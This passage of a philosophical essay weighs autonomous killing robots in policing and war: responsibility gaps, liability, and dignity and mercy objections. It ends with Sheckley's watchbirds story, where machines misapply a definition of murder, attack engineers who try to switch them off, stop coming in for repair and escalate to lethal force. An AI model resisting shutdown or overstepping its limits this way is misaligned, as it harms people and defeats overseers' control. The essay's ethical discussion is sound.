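Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. He says that we treat an enemy "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing him, and that the dead man's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He also gives a practical reason. If courts could not identify war criminals, they could not prosecute them, and armies would behave worse. He accepts that any war will involve some deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that regularly produce such deaths. He thinks this objection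 also applies to anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides whom they kill.

The premise seems at least as plausible for police, who owe protection to everyone on the street, as for soldiers facing an enemy.

### A plumber in a hardware shop

Suppose a city has robots that are allowed to kill a gunman who is about to fire. A plumber named Price takes a faulty cordless drill back to the shop and points it at the assistant to show her that the trigger sticks. A robot mistakes the drill for a pistol and kills him. The manufacturer had tested the robots thoroughly and warned the city that about one in 200 people the robots shot would be harmless. The chief of police read the warning, found that her own officers did worse, and deployed them. The robots have continued to learn since then.

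Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. First, if the manufacturer disclosed the machine's limits, whoever uses it anyway takes over the responsibility. Second, the more a machine learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers wanted or predicted, so blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. In Price's case, the first reason clears the programmers only by passing responsibility to the chief. The second does not fully excuse them, because although the engineers could not have foreseen that Price would die, they chose to let an armed robot go on learning in public. They are to blame for that choice unless it was reasonable.

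People who would blame the officer in charge usually compare an autonomous weapon to artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts the comparison for existing weapons. He thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does, and she would be punished for a decision she did not control.

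The police chief did not choose to kill Price and could not have prevented it that afternoon. But she knew the error rate. If the robots shoot 20 people a year, she should have expected them to kill a harmless person about once every ten years. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion. Artillery officers have no such guarantee either, and it seems to make little moral difference whether the uncertainty comes from the wind or from software. So the chief owes Price's family an answer. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If it was, Sparrow is right that punishing her would be unfair, but she is still responsible in another of the senses distinguished at the start.

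That leaves the robot. Sparrow argues that nothing can be morally responsible unless people could punish it, and that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. The city could scrap the robot, but Price's widow would hardly be satisfied with that as a punishment. Scrapping it would be a punishment only if the robot's suffering mattered so much that people would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it into danger in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots, but Sparrow's argument seems right for present machines.

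Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child with a rifle chooses whom to shoot, so the officer who sent him does not control him, but he is too young to be fully responsible for what he does. Machines may remain in this intermediate position for a long time. Adults can still be held responsible for using child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. Sparrow could answer that Lubanga was blamed for using children at all, and that nobody may have been to blame for a particular killing by a child. Similarly, people might blame the police chief for deploying the robots but not for killing Price.

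### Finding someone to answer

Deane Baker, in his book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, compares the user of an autonomous weapon to someone in charge of a dog. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training page produced with Britain's defence laboratory, develops the comparison. If a military dog attacks the wrong person, its handler or owner is accountable, although neither controls its every movement. The authorities may have the dog killed to protect the public, not as a punishment. Responsibility can also be shared. Someone who looks after a neighbour's dog is accountable if it bites the postman, but so is the neighbour if he never mentioned that it hates postmen. Likewise, a manufacturer that knew its robots confused drills with pistols and didn't say so would share responsibility with the police chief.

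This shows that people can answer for things they only partly control, but not that they deserve punishment. If a well-trained dog on a short lead bites a child, most people expect the handler to apologise and pay, but few would want to send her to prison. In many American states, an owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never been aggressive before. Sparrow's concern about unfair punishment therefore still applies. A robot on patrol is also more like a dog let loose in the city than a dog on a lead, and letting a dog loose there is usually careless in itself.

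Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible and that it makes no sense to blame the machine. But they think punishment could be fair if a person of high rank, such as a general or a president, agreed before deployment to take responsibility for whatever the machines did. They call this a "blank check". A ship's captain similarly takes the blame for her officers' conduct as part of her job. She chose the post, and this responsibility comes with its prestige. An official who risked punishment would have a strong reason to check that the machines were safe, and if nobody was willing to accept responsibility, the government should not use them.

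An obvious objection is that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. If a mother offered to serve her son's sentence for murder, no decent court would let her. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, but they say that consent removes the unfairness, and that responsibility does not always require a causal link to the act. Their proposal seems more convincing as a way to make officials careful than as an account of who deserves blame. The incentive could also be too strong. A police chief who would go to prison if a robot killed an innocent person, but would face no penalty if a murderer did, may reject a machine that would have saved many lives.

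Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He argues that if a weapon genuinely makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and it also has rights, or at least interests that people should take into account. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the people who designed, built and used it. Robillard, who made the same case in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), believes that no machine will ever be a genuine decision-maker. He sees a machine's apparent choice as the combined intentions of many people, carried out by a device. He worries that talk of a gap will encourage engineers to think they are not responsible.

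Sparrow would reply that Robillard leaves out the intermediate position that child soldiers occupy. A simpler reply is that a machine that decides nothing in any deep sense can still cause a death that no careful person could have foreseen. Matthias's Mars vehicle is not a person, yet nobody controlled where it drove. Robillard accepts that there are genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible, but says they are not unique to autonomous weapons. If Price's death was one of these, Robillard and Matthias agree about most of the facts and disagree about whether to call such cases a responsibility gap. Robillard's worry about engineers is still a good one, because they may well claim that an accident was unavoidable when it was not.

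Others consider whether a group can be responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what these weapons do. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, offers an account of collective responsibility for these weapons' failures. Isaac Taylor examines several such accounts in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and finds them of limited use. Some do not fit the case, and even when a group is responsible, the problems people associate with having nobody to blame remain. Price's widow might accept that the police department as a whole was responsible and still feel that no one had answered for her husband's death.

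Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) replied that Taylor's question rarely arises in real armies, because someone is nearly always obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. In the hardware shop, this person is the chief. But if her decision to deploy the robots was reasonable, people would not normally blame her for the terrible result, even though she is responsible for the decision.

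### Whether a gap does any harm

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard rejects both the gap and the attempts to bridge it. He sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machines. People can already respond to harm in many ways besides punishment, such as demanding an explanation or insisting on changes. This is persuasive if "responsible" means having to answer and put things right, but it will not satisfy those who, like Sparrow, think responsibility must include the possibility of deserved punishment.

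In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps can occur but does not think they matter much, because they arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Negligent manufacturers and reckless officers remain blameworthy, so they have as much reason as ever to take care.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection and replied that if a gap is bad by definition, he will deny that there are any. Arguing about the definition therefore does not settle their disagreement.

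Champagne's more substantial argument is that if a machine is truly autonomous, nothing its makers did determined the particular act, so they can always excuse themselves and are no longer under pressure to prevent harm. He compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that choose where to fly. He suggests that nobody would issue one to the police. But the example seems to support Königs. An officer who fired that revolver in a crowded street would be reckless because she knew the bullets went wherever they liked, so she would be to blame for deciding to use it.

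A gap may do harm even when everyone behaved reasonably. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people strongly want to see someone punished for a death, but just punishment requires a person who deserves it. As machines cause more deaths, people will still want punishment, but there will more often be nobody who deserves it. The public may then turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. Something similar has happened in aviation, where Madeleine Clare Elish found that people went on holding pilots responsible for failures even as automatic systems took over more of the flying. People might likewise demand that the police chief go to jail, even if she had made the best decision available.

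Some decisions leave a person feeling that she has wronged someone whatever she does, such as a doctor's choice between two dying patients when there is only one ventilator. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher suggests that leaving such decisions to a machine could spare people the guilt, and that this relief may sometimes be worth a gap in responsibility. An officer who has to shoot a delusional attacker to save a stranger might welcome that relief.

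Price's death was not a tragic choice of this kind, since anybody who recognised the drill would have known not to shoot. The benefit Danaher describes comes mainly from cases where the machine is right to kill someone, even though having to kill them is terrible. But the prospect of guilt also makes people hesitate and look for something milder, so if nobody has to feel guilty about a killing, officials may accept too many killings.

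### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The chief did not intend to kill an innocent man, so she is not guilty of murder in the usual sense, but she could be guilty of a lesser crime. Under the Model Penal Code, the template for American state laws, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manufacturer's warning proves that the chief knew of the risk. But the prosecutor must also show that the risk was unjustifiable, which is hard if her officers made the same mistake more often than the robots. The safer the robots are, the harder it is to convict anyone when they kill the wrong person. It would be much easier to convict the chief if she had concealed bad test results.

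The law of war is stricter about intent. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, writes that the war crimes most relevant to mistaken attacks require direct intent. She is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons. Heller points out that human soldiers already make honest mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible, such as attacking a vehicle they believe is an enemy tank. He thinks a gap in responsibility created by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one.

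Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable, and she doubts that anyone can separate human mistakes from machine mistakes. Programmers choose what a system looks for, and other people label the images or records from which it learns. A targeting system may then count frequent changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as evidence that a man is a fighter, and an officer may attack him because the system put him on a list. If he is a civilian, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the error. Bo also quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how responsibility gets lost in ordinary air strikes. The analyst can blame the commander for pressing him, the commander can blame the intelligence, and civilians die while everybody involved feels innocent. Software adds more people to this chain.

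She expects the law to rely more on recklessness and failures to supervise, and on what harm a system's makers and users could have foreseen. Even then, it may be impossible to prove what caused a mistake if nobody can tell how the software reached its result. These are mostly predictions, since she knew of no war-crimes prosecution over such a system.

An investigator who followed Bo's approach in the hardware shop would ask who selected the training images, whether they included enough power tools, who set the threshold for firing, and why the robot was allowed to keep learning. These questions are much better than asking only who pressed the button, but they don't close the gap in criminal law, because a court has to convict particular people of particular failings. It may find six small oversights, none serious enough for a conviction.

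*Command responsibility* is hard to apply to a robot's actions. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by her forces if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, but a robot cannot form a criminal intent, and its commander cannot punish it. Bo notes that many people nevertheless treat the rule as a "panacea".

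A prosecutor can sometimes charge the commander with her own failure instead. Suppose the robots had already shot at someone holding a hairdryer, and the chief left them on patrol without finding out why. It would then be much easier to blame her for Price's death. The first mistake of a given kind may be nobody's fault, but repeated ones are harder to excuse, so a duty to investigate and report every mistake would narrow the responsibility gap over time.

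### Paying without blame

Compensation is easier to arrange because it does not have to depend on fault. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to spread the cost of accidents that nobody could have prevented. Robillard suggests *strict liability* as a rough model for dividing responsibility in complicated cases. Under strict liability, a person or firm must pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution.

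The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies such liability to software. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. But victims still have to show that the product was defective, and a robot that makes only as many mistakes as its maker disclosed may not count as defective. It would be simpler to make the city pay for every harmless person its robots hurt. This also seems fair, because the city chose to impose the risk for its own benefit and Price did nothing to bring it on himself. McMahan gives a similar reason for thinking that his careful driver should bear the harm her car threatens, although the city would only have to pay money.

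Victims of war have fewer protections. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government had approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. International law generally gives civilians no right to payment for harm from a lawful attack. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2022) that states should have to compensate civilians whether or not the attack was lawful. Civilians harmed by a machine's error could then be compensated without anyone having to establish who was responsible for it.

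The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". Compensation has limits because a large company can treat payments to grieving families as a business expense. That would be harder if the law also required the company to explain each death in public and allowed a regulator to withdraw the machines.

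### Could the gap outweigh the lives?

Suppose police officers in a large country wrongly kill ten people a year, and someone deserves blame for eight of these deaths. Robots doing the same work would wrongly kill four people a year, with nobody to blame for any of them. Replacing the officers would save six innocent lives a year but add two deaths for which nobody is to blame. If having nobody to blame is simply a harm to be weighed against others, it would outweigh the benefit only if, in each of those two deaths, it were worse than three further deaths. That is very hard to believe, even before counting any murders that the robots would prevent and the officers would not.

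To a utilitarian, the responsibility gap matters mainly through its effects. If manufacturers became careless because nobody could blame them, and the robots' mistakes rose from four a year to eleven, the robots would be worse than the officers. But they would be worse because of the extra deaths, which the figures would include. A utilitarian would also count the harm to Danaher's scapegoats and the distress of families who never learn who was at fault.

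Sparrow's first premise is that a weapon is ruled out if it regularly kills people for whose deaths nobody can be responsible, however many lives it saves. Taken strictly, this is an odd way to protect people, because anyone who might be the next Price would be safer with the robots. He might reasonably prefer a smaller risk of dying to a better chance that someone would deserve blame for his death. But Sparrow also says that respect requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill, and that relatives should learn the reasons. A chief who formally accepts responsibility for the robots, investigates each death and explains it to the family largely meets that demand, even if she deserves no punishment.

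A responsibility gap is more dangerous when a government wants one. A ruler who would hesitate to order officers to shoot protesters could send machines with loose settings and call the deaths a software error. Killings might then rise because nobody had to answer for them, and official figures might hide the increase. A law requiring a named official to be responsible for each machine before its first patrol would make that excuse harder to use, without stopping a city from deploying robots that saved lives.

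## Is it wrong for a machine to decide even if it makes fewer mistakes than people?

Suppose a city passes such a law, and its robots make fewer mistakes than its police officers did. Many people would still not want a robot to decide whether someone dies. Heyns, a South African law professor who reported on unlawful killings for the United Nations, separates two questions in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). The first is whether machines can choose targets as well as people. He does not expect perfection, since soldiers often break the laws of war. As a test, he imagines experts examining the results of attacks and trying to tell which ones a machine carried out. The second question is whether machines that pass this test should have the power of life and death. He thinks they should not, even if they would save many lives.

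The main arguments for his answer are based on dignity, reasons, respect and mercy. Nearly all come from writing about war, so they may not apply to someone about to commit a murder, or to a machine that only stuns the attacker.

### Dying by calculation

Heyns and Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, both object that a person should not die because of a calculation that cannot grasp what his life is worth. Their argument is roughly this:

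1. Even a person whom the state may lawfully kill has a dignity that it must respect.
2. Respecting it requires that whoever decides to kill him understand the value of a human life.
3. A machine cannot understand this.
4. So a machine must not decide to kill anyone, however accurate it is.

Heyns notes that the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is physically absent when it kills someone. With an autonomous weapon, he says, people are psychologically absent too, because nobody decides at the time to fire at this person. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) connects the argument to Kant's idea that people should never treat one another as mere objects. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) accepts that naming an official to answer for each robot might solve the problem of accountability, but considers respect for human life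 a harder requirement for a machine to meet.

The argument appeals to campaigners because it still applies however good the engineering gets. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) recommend it over the more common complaint that robots will hit civilians, partly because that complaint suggests it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe.

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, argued in 2016 that people use the word "dignity" too loosely, and that it makes little difference to the victim whether a manned or an unmanned weapon kills him. Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways but finds that other weapons do too, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, says that supporters of a ban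 have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons have and all other weapons lack. For example, artillery also kills people nobody has identified, and drone pilots also kill from safety. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) suggests that a precise machine that killed instantly might be better for dignity than a crude weapon that left people to die slowly.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that the supposed violations of dignity would often be invisible. This point is weaker, because someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out.

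Heyns can partly answer the comparison with bombs, because an officer has at least judged that this target should be hit. But people also decided that a robot may shoot anyone who is about to kill, and the robot applies their rule. Heyns wants a person to consider the individual case as well. One good reason is that the case may be unusual, like that of the plumber whose drill looked like a pistol. But shooting the plumber would be a mistake, and the robots in this city make fewer mistakes than people. Heyns's remaining argument is that people owe a man their attention before he is killed, even if it would not change the outcome.

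That claim has some appeal. Most people would probably want a human judge at a murder trial even if a computer convicted fewer innocent people. But a trial lasts for days and gives the accused a chance to speak, while an officer who has one second to stop a gunman can hardly give him the attention that Heyns has in mind. MacIntosh (2017) disagrees with the claim and argues that the highest ideals of law and morality require people to hand over both judging and enforcement to robots.

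### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections. One is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine will make moral mistakes. This matters less if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people anyway. The other applies even to a machine that never makes one:

1. Someone who kills, even when killing is allowed, ought to do it for the right reasons.
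2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So there is always something wrong with letting a machine kill.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers who follow all the rules. One is a racist who enjoys killing people of another race but only shoots those he is allowed to shoot. The other is a sociopath who is not moved by moral considerations. They think people are rightly uneasy about sending either to war. Some sociopaths will get into any army, but it would be much worse for a government to recruit large numbers of them as a matter of policy. Purves and colleagues think using autonomous weapons would be similar.

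One reply is that the people who deploy the machine have reasons, even if it doesn't. The police chief has a good reason for sending out her robots, which is to save lives. It is also doubtful that bad motives make a justified killing wrong. Suppose an officer has hated a man for years and is delighted to find him about to shoot a grocer, because she can now lawfully kill him. Her delight reflects badly on her character, but she should still save the grocer. Judith Jarvis Thomson, among others, has argued that whether a person may do something does not depend on the intention with which she would do it.

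The Gradient challenges the second premise indirectly. It argues that a useful military robot would have to tell friend from foe, as soldiers do, and respond appropriately when people blame it for a mistake. Such a robot would adjust its behaviour to moral criticism, which is more than the sociopath does. Purves and colleagues could answer that adjusting is not enough, because acting for a reason involves regarding something *as* a reason.

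This dispute matters less than it seems, because Purves and colleagues do not want an absolute ban. They say their objection never disappears but can be outweighed, for example if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They compare ordinary landmines with imaginary ones that can recognise civilians and spare them. The imaginary mines would choose whom to kill without having reasons, but sparing civilians would make them better in one important way. So if the city's robots are much better than its officers, the argument from reasons may allow the city to use them.

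### Treating people like vermin

Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to a person on purpose must be aimed at him "as a subject". On this view, soldiers can shoot an enemy and still treat him as a fellow human being. Sparrow says this relationship between people seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, because in some sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

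But he sees a problem with this. If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing, and she can stand in the right relationship to her enemies even if she doesn't know who they are. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know either. Landmines kill whoever happens to step on them. Sparrow therefore turns to a different argument:

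1. Even in war, people must show respect for their enemies' humanity.
2. What counts as respect depends partly on a society's shared understanding of it.
3. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin.
4. So killing by robot is disrespectful, and wrong even when the target is legitimate.

Sparrow compares this with mutilating the dead, which is a war crime even though a corpse feels no pain, because it expresses contempt. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation. The comparison is also a reply to the objection that a missile does the same damage whether a robot or a pilot fires it. Sparrow argues that the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile, and that her choice of weapon can express disrespect even if the wounds are identical.

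In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory", since using bombs and mines shows no more respect than using robots. They also think that if an army is permitted to send soldiers but could expect robots to kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it. Both helped to write the argument from reasons, so they are not simply defending the weapons.

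Their point about bombs and mines is a good reply to the claim that nobody decides, but a weaker one to the argument from shared attitudes, since people might accept bombs and still find robots degrading. Sparrow himself says the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines, and he admits that a case based on convention is weaker than critics of robot weapons might like. He still thinks it is enough to justify a treaty against robot weapons.

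For a city, the dependence on convention is a serious weakness. The survey that Sparrow cites was about robots licensed to kill, and people may feel differently about a robot that protects children from a gunman. Their feelings may also change as they get used to such robots. A widespread feeling of being disrespected can also be a prejudice. Many men would once have felt humiliated if a policewoman arrested them, and that was a poor reason not to hire policewomen. Public revulsion is some evidence that a practice is degrading, but the city should also ask what people object to, and whether they would still object if they knew how many lives are at stake.

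### Mercy and refusal

George Orwell fought in the Spanish Civil War and later described an enemy soldier who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was allowed to shoot him but didn't, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues more generally that people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible.

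The argument also covers people who refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, which soon collapsed. Put as premises:

1. People who receive an order to kill sometimes refuse.
2. These refusals save lives and make it harder for rulers to carry out cruel plans.
3. A machine that always obeys never refuses.
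4. So replacing people with such machines removes a protection against cruelty.

Better accuracy does not help, because a robot that shoots exactly the protesters its government has named has made no mistake.

MacIntosh's view of law suggests one reply, that mercy can be unfair. An officer may spare a frightened boy who reminds her of her son and shoot another boy who is just as frightened. Kevin Jon Heller adds that soldiers who can feel compassion also feel fear and rage, and that sparing a lawful target can have unintended bad consequences. For example, the half-dressed man Orwell spared might have killed someone the next day.

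People also refuse less often than the argument suggests. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse those who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a town in Poland. Only about a dozen stepped forward at once, according to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992). Browning estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads eventually avoided shooting, while the others murdered about 1,500 people.

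Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, worry about systematic, unemotional killing, which a robot's lack of anger would not prevent. They begin with letters between the philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, an American pilot tormented by guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology was turning people into parts of a machine, able to do terrible things without knowing it. Eatherly's guilt came too late to save anyone, but an official who expects to feel guilty may refuse to take part before anyone is killed.

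Engineers could also build robots that refuse unlawful orders, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed. Such robots might refuse more reliably than the men at Józefów. But a government that controls the software can remove the restriction from every robot at once. The argument from refusal is therefore a good reason to keep the software out of the government's sole control, and to keep enough human officers that the government still depends on them. It is a weaker reason to ban a robot that can only respond to someone aiming a gun.

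### Imaginary soldiers and real ones

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Like Arkin, he argues that real soldiers judge badly under stress, citing decades of psychological research. In one ordinary military practice, soldiers fire into an area where enemies may be hiding, without knowing whom they will hit or carefully considering the value of an individual's life.

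This criticism applies to an argument in *Robots and respect* about innocent people. Sparrow suggests that the standard for protecting them should be perfection. A soldier who wrongly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this by saying that others kill three. So it may also be wrong to send a machine that will predictably kill some civilians, even if it kills fewer than soldiers would. But a police chief knows that her officers will kill some innocent people too, although she can't say which officers will do it. If knowing this makes it wrong to send the robots, it seems to make it wrong to send the officers as well.

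Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that they know of no critic whose argument depends on soldiers being good. They care that a soldier, however flawed, understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it, even when firing into an area without knowing who is there. They object to judging people and machines by the same standards of effectiveness, because the laws of war developed around fallible human beings.

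They also doubt that the machines are as good as Heller expects. He cites a system that recognises hidden weapons with "nearly 95% certainty", but that figure comes from a company's promotional video. The company designed the system for places such as shopping malls and hotels, so the figure is poor evidence about battlefields. The system is closer to what a city would need to prevent murders, but a promotional video is weak evidence for that use too.

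Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that companies exaggerate. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where the state that wants to use it can show that the weapon follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, and he accepts that this may never be possible in crowded cities. But he asks what moral objection would remain if the machines did kill fewer civilians. He complains that Schwarz and Renic never explain how human understanding makes war less violent.

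Schwarz and Renic are right that a soldier who understands killing differs from a machine that doesn't, and a deontologist does not have to show that the difference saves lives. In that respect, Heller asks her the wrong question. But she does owe an explanation to the people who will die if the state rejects the safer machine, and the fact that the soldiers who kill them understand what they are doing is a weak one.

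### From soldiers to a gunman

A soldier may be a conscript who has done nothing wrong, and in most wars his enemies are allowed to shoot him while he is asleep. He would understandably resent being killed by a machine that nobody aimed at him. But a man pointing a gun at a grocer has chosen to threaten an innocent person, and he can usually save himself by dropping the gun.

A gunman who is liable to defensive harm cannot complain about being stopped, but he keeps his dignity. The police still may not torture him once he is in handcuffs, so he can also object to the way they stop him. That objection seems much weaker than a conscript's, though. A police dog does not understand the value of life or act for moral reasons, and many people would accept its use against a gunman if nothing else could stop him in time.

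Mercy towards a gunman matters more when there is time to talk, because a good officer may persuade a suicidal man to put down his gun. So a city has a good reason to require a human to decide when someone is holding a weapon but not attacking anyone. The company that flies drones in schools plans to do this when a child walks down a corridor with a gun. If the child is already shooting, showing him mercy may lead to other children's deaths.

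The arguments from dignity and reasons become much weaker when the machine does not kill. Courts in many American states order drunk drivers to fit a device that tests their breath and stops the car from starting if they have been drinking. No human judges each attempt to drive, but few people think this violates anyone's dignity. A stun is more serious because it hurts, and because the machine picks out one person in public. The argument from respect may apply better to a stun than to a bullet, since farmers use electric shocks to control cattle. Heyns prefers the term "autonomous weapons" to "lethal autonomous weapons" partly because police use of less-lethal ones raises some of the same problems. Refusal matters just as much with stuns, because a government can use shocks to break up a protest.

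Long detention is different again, because officials have plenty of time to look at each case. If a program puts a man in a high-security prison for a year and nobody looks at his case, he has no chance to explain himself and no official has a chance to take pity on him. The demand for human attention is therefore reasonable here, and it is easy to meet.

### What the grocer could say

Suppose the city bans its robots because of these arguments, and a gunman kills a grocer whom a robot would have saved. Before he died, the grocer could have asked why sparing the gunman the indignity of being stopped by a machine mattered more than his own life.

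A utilitarian would agree with him. A deontologist does not simply add up lives, but she can also agree, by comparing the two men's complaints. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it, and he tests rules by the objections that individuals have to them. The grocer objects to the ban because it leads to his death. The gunman objects only to how the robot stops him, since an officer could lawfully have shot him, so the grocer's objection is clearly stronger.

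A deontologist could answer that the grocer may demand protection only by permissible means. He could not, for example, ask the police to torture the gunman's daughter until her father dropped the gun. That is true, but the daughter has done nothing to deserve torture, while the robot uses force on the man who created the danger and can end it. If being stopped by a machine wrongs him at all, it seems strange to expose the grocer to more danger to avoid that wrong.

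Some writers make a similar argument about war, claiming that robots are fair to use because civilians would prefer them to badly trained soldiers. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the army threatens the civilians with its soldiers if they refuse the robots. This is a good point about an invading army, but a city did not create the threat to the grocer. Its residents can also vote to reject the robots and keep human officers.

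People shot by a robot by mistake have as serious a complaint as the grocer, since they lose their lives too. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends killer robots without relying on the total number of lives saved, and treats whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly as the crucial issue. If everyone in the city is safer with the robots, nobody can reasonably complain beforehand about the city's decision to use them. But fewer mistakes overall may not make everyone safer. Suppose the officers wrongly kill ten people a year, five from each of two equally large groups, and the robots wrongly kill six, all from one group. The city as a whole is safer, but that group is at greater risk than before. Its members could fairly ask the city to fix the robots before sending them out.

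The grocer's complaint also holds only if no human could have saved him just as well. If a remote pilot could have stopped the gunman in time, the city could have respected everyone's objections and kept the grocer alive.

A complaint like the grocer's would not justify confining someone because of a forecast, since a man confined only for his high risk score objects to losing his freedom at all, not just to the machine's part in the decision.

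## Can a machine be told what counts as murder?

The grocer's complaint assumes that a robot can tell a murderer from everybody else. Someone has to give it a definition, or train it on examples. In Sheckley's story, the engineer Macintyre says that the watchbirds work from five conditions and calls the result foolproof:

1. The machine's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
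2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Most murderers give off certain chemical and electrical signs.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without these signs.
5. The machine can detect them from data that fit the definition of murder.

The definition doesn't mention people or say that murder is unlawful. At first this hardly matters. Scientists found the signs by studying human murderers, so a machine that reacts only to the signs will mostly stop human murderers. But the last two conditions, which drive the learning circuits, make it search for murders that lack the signs, and it can identify those only by the definition.

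### From a hired killer to a parked car

The learning circuits work well at first, helping the watchbirds find Greco, the hired killer who feels nothing. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Another breaks up an execution, and others stop a farmer from whipping his horse and a hunter from shooting a deer. One drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and his patient dies. All the acts they stop fit the definition as written, including the surgery, because the definition makes no exception for cutting into a living organism to heal it.

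Other failures come from applying words too broadly. When engineers start switching watchbirds off, the rest conclude that they are living organisms themselves, because they perform most of the functions of one. They now count switching one off as murder, so they attack the engineer who tries it and stop returning for repairs. They apply the same reasoning to cars, and a driver who reaches for his ignition key gets knocked back in his seat.

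The wider definition also distorts the murder count, which the watchbirds use to judge whether mild shocks work. Once swatting a fly counts as murder, the count soars, and the watchbirds take this as proof that mild shocks have failed. Their original instructions allow them to kill a murderer if all other means fail, so they start giving lethal shocks.

Meanwhile, the machines protect people less and less. Violent crime halves early on and then halves again, but by the end a police captain reports that homicide is up 50 percent, because a few thousand machines are guarding cars and spiders instead of people.

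### What the law asks

In English law, murder is the unlawful killing of a human being with the intention to kill or cause really serious harm. The watchbirds' definition differs on almost every point.

| Element | In law | For a watchbird |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | A human being | Any living organism |
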